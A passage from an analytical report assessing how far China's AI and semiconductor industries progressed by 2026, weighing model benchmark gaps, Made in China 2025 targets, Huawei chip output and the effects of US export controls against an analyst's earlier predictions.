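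The American technology executives whose warnings Ella reported had a similar incentive. They feared that China would soon be ahead, while many Chinese specialists worried about how to catch up. Both fears strengthened the case for more spending at home, so neither reliably shows who was ahead.

The range of suppliers makes it harder for Washington to design restrictions. Most of the private companies and research institutions in the CSET data are not under American sanctions. In CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI*, McFaul says the variety of technologies shows that America has limited ability to constrain Chinese military modernisation. Bresnick sees momentum towards a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy", although broad bans could also end useful research partnerships. The 5G campaign mainly targeted two large manufacturers with well-known products. To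 cut off the army's AI suppliers, American officials would have to identify hundreds of mostly small companies, many of which also have civilian customers.

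## How far has China come, and how well does Ella's reading hold up?

Searches turned up no text since 2021 in which Ella judges China's progress in AI or chips, so the comparison of Ella's earlier claims with evidence from 2025 and 2026 is this report's, not Ella's.

Three of Ella's claims are specific enough to check: that state direction would make China a serious competitor, that Beijing was working towards independence in chips and software, and that the US and Chinese technology sectors might separate.

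### The gap between the best models

In early December 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. Kimi came 12th, according to Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American AI Models Ahead Again?").

Kimi's December score is 28 per cent below Claude's, but the gap had looked much smaller a few months earlier. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent.

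Much of that jump probably comes from a change to the index. Artificial Analysis revised it in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished tests. On the previous version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world. Qi thinks the change was reasonable, because what matters now is whether a model can work alone for a long time on hard problems, and the older tests may have hidden an existing gap.

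Estimates of the gap in months also show China falling further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, wrote that the American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine months.

The American tech industry was therefore wrong to warn that China would overtake the United States in advanced AI within five years, a warning Ella reported in 2019 without endorsing it. The 2017 AI plan's more modest goal for 2025, to lead the world in some technologies, looks closer to what happened. By mid-2026 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software over many steps with little help.

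China also has many more developers near the frontier than the United States. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. But each Chinese company has much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

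### Made in China 2025 after ten years

Ella wrote in 2018 that Made in China 2025 could turn China into a "strategic competitor" of Israel. The fullest test of the plan is a staff study for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, compared the results with a semi-official 2015 list of more than 250 targets. They found that China had broadly met its goals in about half the sectors: electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines and medical devices, ships, and space equipment.

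The shortfalls are easiest to see in the share of China's own market that domestic producers were supposed to win.

| Product | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50% by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 50% by 2020 | 16% in the third quarter of 2024 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% by 2025 | About 33% |
| Industrial robots | 70% by 2025 | 52% in 2024 |
| Farm machinery | 95% by 2025 | 90% in 2023 |
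| Airliners | 10% by 2025 | 7% in 2024 |

An industry can miss its target and still make a lot of progress. Chinese robot makers almost tripled their share of their home market from 18 per cent in 2015. Farm machinery, on the other hand, was already at 90 per cent in 2016, and its share did not grow. The chip goals were projections rather than formal targets, and the semiconductor analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey thought they rested on "highly questionable assumptions".

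China's share of world capacity for older, simpler chips, used in cars and household electronics, rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. Many analysts think it is still at least two years behind in advanced chips, which matter most for AI. State-led investment in China's chip industry since 2014 had passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the United States set aside under its CHIPS Act. Ella gave the same $150 billion figure for chip subsidies in 2019.

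Blaugher and colleagues found that China did worst in markets where a few foreign companies guard the know-how and a newcomer has to invest heavily before selling anything. Advanced chips have both features. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025), a review for the US Chamber of Commerce, gives a similar list of factors that helped: heavy capital spending, a large home market (often with state support) and a young industry with no established leader. Electric cars fit that description well.

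Robotics offers some support for Ella's account of foreign takeovers. China wanted one or two of the world's top five robot companies, and it has one because the Chinese conglomerate Midea bought the German company Kuka in 2016. China's leading home-grown robot makers each have less than 2 per cent of the world market. Chinese military production lines now also use Kuka's robot arms.

Takeovers were only one route. Rhodium Group describes how Beijing also pressed foreign companies to move advanced production and research to China if they wanted to keep selling there. China's imports fell as a result, even where foreign companies still owned the know-how. Ella's investment papers concentrate on what Chinese companies bought abroad, so they give this route much less attention than it deserves.

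It is harder to say how much of the success Made in China 2025 caused. China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015, thanks to earlier state support. Rhodium Group also found "profound waste", with local governments paying for duplicate projects while productivity growth stagnated. AI was not originally part of the plan, so the plan deserves little direct credit for DeepSeek or Kimi.

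China is a much stronger industrial competitor than it was in 2018, so Ella's general claim holds up. The narrower claim about Israel is largely untested, because both studies compare China with the world's leading manufacturers. Chinese brands took almost 69 per cent of Israel's electric car sales in 2024, according to Chen and Bruni in *Israeli Media Examines Trade and Tech Relations with China*, but Israel has no mass-market carmaker to compete with them.

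### Self-reliance in chips

Ella's 2021 phrase for the aim of Made in China 2025, "technological independence", still describes Chinese policy well. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa noted that the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. He also pointed to the plan's call for "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI. In the same forum, Paul Triolo argued that Beijing now wanted to build a whole domestic system of chips, software, data and cloud services, rather than just catch up in chip manufacturing.

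Much of the plan is about using scarce chips better. Kendra Schaefer explained that the state would pool computing power nationally, send work to data centres with spare capacity and stop local officials from building centres nobody needs. A state-backed think tank puts China's use of cloud services at about 28 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the United States, so a lot of Chinese hardware sits in small, inefficient installations. Schaefer said the plan focuses on this because money can do little more to speed up chip research, whereas the state can reorganise data centres directly.

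The government promotes domestic technology mostly through commercial incentives. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in government purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Charles Sun noted that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final, because public contracts increasingly require it. Profit motivates these companies, as it does the army's private suppliers, alongside the party influence that Ella stressed.

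China has made less progress on the hardware itself. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use. From that, they estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022 that is the usual yardstick. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

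The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei also trails Nvidia in chip production, which matters because comparing single sites could mislead if China spread its chips over more of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's six million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

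Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Chinese versions of those machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. According to Epoch AI, the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

Some of the chips counted as Chinese were also partly made in Taiwan. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The dies went into the Ascend 910B and 910C, which Cottier and Bye think fill Horinger. China's flagship domestic data centre may therefore run partly on dies made in Taiwan.

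Developers' use of the chips is more encouraging for Beijing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that by October 2025 Chinese companies had started to run strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, on chips such as Huawei's Ascend, and to train some models on domestic chips. But the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek was still running most of its output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Chinese chips also come with buggy and poorly documented software, which is one reason Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

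China's greatest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's expansion of its power supply could help narrow the gap. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years, according to figures Jeremy Wallace gave in DigiChina's forum. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a problem, as a commentary in Fortune (2025) argued, but it cannot make up for chips that Huawei is unable to produce.

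### Are the two sectors separating?

In 2019, Segev, Ella and Orion thought the two countries could decouple in phone networks. In AI, the two are separating much faster in chips than in models.

Even in chips the break is far from complete. Chinese companies are renting foreign computing power equivalent to about one million H100s in 2026, according to Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China Gets Round US Sanctions through the Cloud"), which draws on the South China Morning Post. That is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger and more than Huawei's output for the year, which is roughly 750,000 H100s if each chip matches the Ascend 950. Rented capacity is forecast to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

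That forecast may already be out of date. Parekh writes that in November 2026, Washington and the American AI companies moved at the same time to cut Chinese developers off from smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. If they succeed, those developers will have to rely much more on Huawei.

Models cross borders more easily, because Chinese companies give many of them away. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. In DigiChina's forum, Sun called this a commercial bet that, when computing power is scarce, a company can give away its model and compete on efficiency. China's government promised in its 2026 work report to support open-source AI communities. Chorzempa pointed out that the US government also favours open models, but wants American ones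 that can rival China's.

This doesn't look much like the split between two camps of suppliers that Segev and colleagues expected in 5G. A phone operator that installs Huawei's equipment depends on Huawei for years, whereas an American company can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips and replace the model later. Their forecast was right about Washington's intentions and may yet prove right about hardware. It fits AI models less well, as long as Chinese companies keep giving theirs away.

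### Do export controls slow China down or speed up self-reliance?

The United States introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China in October 2022. Defenders of the controls point to China's low chip output. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make four million AI chips in 2027, a very generous figure, and found that Huawei would still produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Blaugher and colleagues also think the controls probably delayed China's advanced chip industry.

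Critics answer that scarcity has made Chinese companies more inventive. Hugging Face links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and credits the shortage with many of the innovations in Chinese open models. The link to chip production is only a correlation, and Beijing had been investing heavily in chips for eight years before the controls began. Kanner and Ella had already described Beijing's worry about foreign technology in 2017, so the controls did not create the self-reliance policy.

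Writing for Ella's former institute in February 2025, Sobelman and Genkin accepted parts of both arguments. They examined the claim that DeepSeek had matched Western models for under $6 million. That sum covered only the final training run of one model, V3. With data centres, staff and hardware included, the estimated total was about $500 million. DeepSeek had also bought its chips before the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, so its success was weak evidence about whether the tighter rules worked.

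Sobelman and Genkin played down the engineering too much. They wrote that DeepSeek's savings matched an industry trend in which efficiency triples every year. Meta released Llama 3.1 five months before DeepSeek released V3, and over that period the trend would explain a saving of about 1.6 times. Their own cost figures imply that Llama needed about 11 times as many processor-hours as V3. Llama may have been unusually inefficient, but the trend alone cannot explain a difference that large.

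They concluded that the controls had been "too successful" because Washington's chip cutoff had forced Chinese companies to find methods that needed fewer chips. They expected American companies to copy those methods and stay ahead with better hardware, while China kept "strategic parity". The first half of that forecast has held up. The second half looked right in mid-2026 but now looks doubtful, at least on the revised Artificial Analysis index.

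Arcesati (2026), in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, gives good reason to doubt that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on Nvidia, as some opponents of the controls hope. When the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers, Beijing planned for controlled use of foreign chips in the most demanding work while Huawei caught up. Reports at the time described up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies for Chinese chip companies. On this evidence, Beijing will pursue self-reliance whether or not Washington allows sales, and American policy mainly affects how much computing power Chinese developers have in the meantime.
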